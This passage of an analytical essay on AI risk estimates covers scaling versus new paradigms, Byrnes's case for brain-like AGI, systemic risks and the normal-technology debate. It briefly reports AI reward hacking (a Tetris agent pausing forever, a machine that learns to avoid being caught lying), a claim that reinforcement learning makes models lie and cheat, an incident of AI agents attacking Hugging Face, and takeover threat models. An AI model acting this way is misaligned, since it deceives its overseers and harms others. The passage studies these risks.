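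The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, but the formula shows why alternatives to scaling matter so much to sceptics' risk estimates. A change in *a* affects the total in proportion to 1 − *s*, which is large for anyone who doubts scaling. If Ben raised his estimate for other methods by ten percentage points, his total risk would rise by 0.9 points, while the same increase in his estimate for scaling would add only 0.4.

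### How soon another method might come

Carla's low estimate of risk depends heavily on the 5 percent chance she gives to other methods. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues against this kind of confidence in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that nothing replaces it within the next *x* years is t / (t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five.

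Over the 24 years to 2050, the same rule gives a probability of 24/33, or 73 percent, for an advance as big as the transformer, and 24/40, or 60 percent, for one as big as deep learning. Ben's estimate is also 60 percent. To get Carla's 5 percent from the rule, the last comparable advance would have to be about 450 years old.

This doesn't refute Carla. Lindy's Law is based only on age, and an advance as big as the transformer might not produce AGI. She may think AGI will take four or five such advances. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), suggest that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. But someone as confident as Carla needs a reason to think that the missing pieces are numerous or very hard to find, and a list of things that language models do badly isn't enough.

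Alexander expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects companies to exploit it quickly, because they spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the computing power now exists. If language models stopped improving, he thinks companies would need only a few months to try the alternatives they already have. That seems too quick, given that LeCun and his colleagues spent about ten years on filling in missing pixels without getting it to work.

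### When the danger depends on the route

So far, Anna and Ben have assumed that AGI is equally dangerous however people build it. Suppose they keep the 10 percent risk for scaled-up language models but assign a different risk, *n*, to a new architecture. Anna's total risk becomes 0.08 + 0.05*n*, and Ben's becomes 0.01 + 0.54*n*. If *n* is 3 percent, Anna's total is 8.2 percent and Ben's is 2.6 percent. If *n* is 30 percent, Anna's total rises to 9.5 percent and Ben's to 17.2 percent. The totals are equal when *n* is about 14 percent. So if Ben, the sceptic about scaling, thinks a new architecture is moderately more dangerous than language models, he should be more worried than Anna.

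There are some grounds for a low estimate of risk. People could in principle read the goal of a system like the one LeCun proposes, inspect its plan and veto it. Nobody can do this with a language model, because its goals are spread through its connections in a way that researchers only partly understand.

But a plan made of learned representations is a long list of numbers, which is harder for people to read than the words in which language models do much of their reasoning. A new architecture might also make much of the existing safety work useless, since researchers have developed their tests and training methods on language models. It could improve very suddenly, because the data centres and engineers it would need are already there. And if it hadn't learned from human writing, people's intuitions would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

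### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has developed the pessimistic case in detail. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, and he is far more worried than most people who think they will. He reluctantly said 90 percent when asked for his probability of doom in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026).

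Byrnes fears "brain-like AGI", by which he means a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet, not a simulated brain. The algorithm would use the tricks that let people build companies and invent sciences. It would learn by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world, so he expects it to have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games on its own, than with Claude.

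In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that a competent AI needs some way to select good actions, since random ones almost never add up to a proof or a business. He thinks language models do this mostly by imitating human writing. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, an untrained network has a 10^−50 chance of writing a difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1 percent, and later training raises it to 30 percent. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement. He thinks the model also learns ordinary decency from this imitation, because people who are nice in writing usually aren't planning to betray anyone.

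Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI could learn everything about how people treat each other without wanting to treat them well. He gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but an observer who doesn't want ice cream still has no desire to queue. People do pick up the desire to treat others well from one another, which Byrnes attributes to inborn social instincts. A brain-like AGI would get its desires from a reward function written in code, and nobody knows how to write one that produces kindness.

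*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives examples of how simple attempts to make artificial superintelligence (ASI) behave well go wrong. If a machine's goal is to make someone happy, drugging her by force is one way to achieve it. If the machine loses points for lying, it learns not to get caught. Reinforcement learning programs have long exploited such loopholes. For example, one paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

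Byrnes doesn't think that sticking with language models would reduce the risk. If the models keep relying on imitation, he expects that they will never get far beyond what people already know, and that someone will eventually reach superintelligence another way. If developers do push them further, he thinks they will do it by training the models much harder for results, which would erode the decent behavior the models learned from human text.

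He tends to put the new paradigm 5 to 25 years away. He expects at most two years between when it still seems irrelevant to AGI and when superintelligence arrives, which would leave very little time to study the paradigm. He has also argued in essays that LeCun's design and Sutton and David Silver's proposal for learning from experience each have an unsolved alignment problem.

Byrnes's argument is weakest where he assumes that models will gradually lose their decency. A reader of the 2026 essay objected that a model built on imitation might keep humanlike goals as reinforcement learning made it more capable. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box, with a virtual world to explore, for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented science. Byrnes argued that for the models to do the same, something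 would have to select which new ideas to keep, and that this selection would gradually dilute whatever they had learned from human text. That is plausible over thousands of years, but less convincing for a model only somewhat more capable than today's, which might already be able to do most AI research.

The interviewer, Liron Shapira, largely shares Byrnes's fears, but said that Claude's coding agent had made him slightly less worried because it would work for a while, then stop and wait for the next instruction. Byrnes replied that he expects more powerful AI to have a different disposition because it will be a different kind of AI. This is consistent, but it means that good behaviour by language models is hardly evidence against his main fear. His beliefs about language models themselves are easier to check. He thinks reinforcement learning makes them more inclined to lie and cheat, and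 he cites users' complaints about reasoning models. If companies keep adding reinforcement learning and the models become more honest, he will have been wrong about something important.

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but he withdrew the word in the interview because they may keep improving in some ways, as chess engines do, without ever matching the brain in others. He also supposed that he would have been surprised by how powerful they had become, but he still expected them to struggle more as they got further from their training data. The open problems that AI solved later in 2026 are evidence against that expectation, although a model can check its work in mathematics. Byrnes points out that people invented mathematics without software to check their proofs.

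Even Byrnes thinks the problem has a solution. He believes human brains also learn by reinforcement and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He spends much of his time trying to work out how social instincts keep them from being so.

### Danger without AGI

Limits on language models are much less reassuring about dangers that don't require AGI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues the wrong goals) and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI becomes part of society. Examples of systemic risks include power concentrating in a few hands, people losing skills they have handed over to AI, and so much generated text that nobody can easily tell what is true. These can all happen without any one system misbehaving. One respondent to Field's 2025 survey thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was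 that it comes from rogue AI, and considered the real problem to be "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

Whether such harms count as serious depends on the threshold used. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Misuse of a limited model could be catastrophic, for example if it helped someone engineer a pandemic, but such a model is unlikely to take permanent control of the world. Byrnes told Shapira that language models might be able to wipe out humanity, but not to run the world by themselves afterwards.

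Suppose Anna and Carla each add an independent 2 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050 caused by AI that falls short of AGI. Anna's total rises from 8.5 to 10.3 percent. Carla's more than doubles, from about 1.5 to 3.4 percent, so AI that she considers limited now accounts for most of the risk she sees. The limits may even add to that risk if, as Marcus fears, people widely use unreliable systems.

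### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor offer another reassurance, which doesn't depend on language models being limited. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will be profound but slow. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide this change into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. For example, language models are a method, and a code editor built on one is a product. In early adoption, individuals begin to make simple apps with the editor. The deeper changes come later, with adaptation.

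Each stage has its own speed limits. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, and air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape the outcome. They say this applies to every kind of AI, and that they aren't predicting that AI progress will stall. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

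Slow adoption explains why the economy won't change quickly, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for that separately. They think controlling AI isn't especially hard and doesn't require giving it the right values first. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. A reader can accept their view of the economy and reject all of these claims. Institutional caution slows adoption at banks and hospitals, but criminals can use AI, and developers can test it, without a committee's approval. If LeCun is right that bad sandboxes were to blame when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that harm didn't depend on any customer adopting the technology.

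In a long 2025 reply, Alexander thought the disagreement depended on recursive self-improvement, which the essay barely discussed. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that an AI can't remove bottlenecks outside itself by improving its own design, and that the field was far from recursive self-improvement. The second point looks less plausible now if METR is even roughly right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

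Narayanan and Kapoor also disagreed with Alexander about the limits of human ability. Their essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that people's ability depends on their tools and training, which keep improving. By July 2026 AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on one benchmark, which doesn't refute the prediction about forecasting but does make it look precarious.

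*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another challenge. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives handing over most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives would still formally be in charge, but they couldn't correct much if they no longer understood the decisions they were approving. Society would then have far fewer chances to shape the outcome than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

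In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) take a view closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They criticise writers who write as if AGI will magically dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

The disagreement matters for policy because *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and adapt, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that this warning doesn't apply to laws against harms that already exist, such as deepfakes.

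### Whether fear shapes the forecast

Some people may decide how dangerous AI is before they form a view of the technology, the reverse of the order assumed so far. Researchers who find talk of extinction absurd or unbearable have a motive to believe that AI will soon stall, while those whose jobs and friends are in AI safety have a motive to believe that it won't. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the author admits to feeling the same way. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

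Groups can have this effect even on people with no personal motive. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary and interpretations of evidence that reinforce one another, and newcomers to a group may pick up the whole bundle at once. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after many people found OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 disappointing, although the essay's argument doesn't depend on models being disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the surge to misunderstanding, but one would also expect it if many people held "AI is overrated" and "AI isn't dangerous" as a single attitude.

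In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon were more confident that AI could be switched off. That confidence may be why they wanted AGI soon, or wanting AGI may have made them more confident.

Researchers can't tell these apart with a survey that asks each person once. They would have to return to the same people and ask separately about each part of the calculation: the chance that current methods reach AGI by a certain year, the chance that something else does if they fail, the danger by each route, and the danger without AGI. They could then check whether changes in these answers account for changes in a person's total risk estimate. Suppose a run of weak models leads Ben to halve his estimate for scaling, from 10 percent to 5. By his own numbers, his total risk should fall only from 6.4 percent to 6.2. If he now says 3 percent, his new view of scaling can't explain most of the drop,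 and he probably just feels calmer about AI in general.

The order in which people change their views would also help show which belief influences the other. If they usually revise their technical forecasts before their estimates of danger, they are probably inferring the danger from the forecasts. If they become alarmed or relaxed first, that reaction is probably shaping what they expect from scaling. The best test would be news about only one of the two subjects. For example, a reliable way to detect deception in AI should lower people's estimates of the danger without affecting what they expect from scaling. The Hugging Face attack would be a poor test because it showed both that agents were capable and that they were hard to control.

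The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the right structure for testing whether beliefs about progress change before beliefs about risk, since it surveys the same people repeatedly and has asked them about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. It would have to survey them often, because opinion can change within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts came to expect AGI later, and that opinion reversed within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools". An annual survey could have recorded that he changed his mind, but not whether his view of the danger had changed first.
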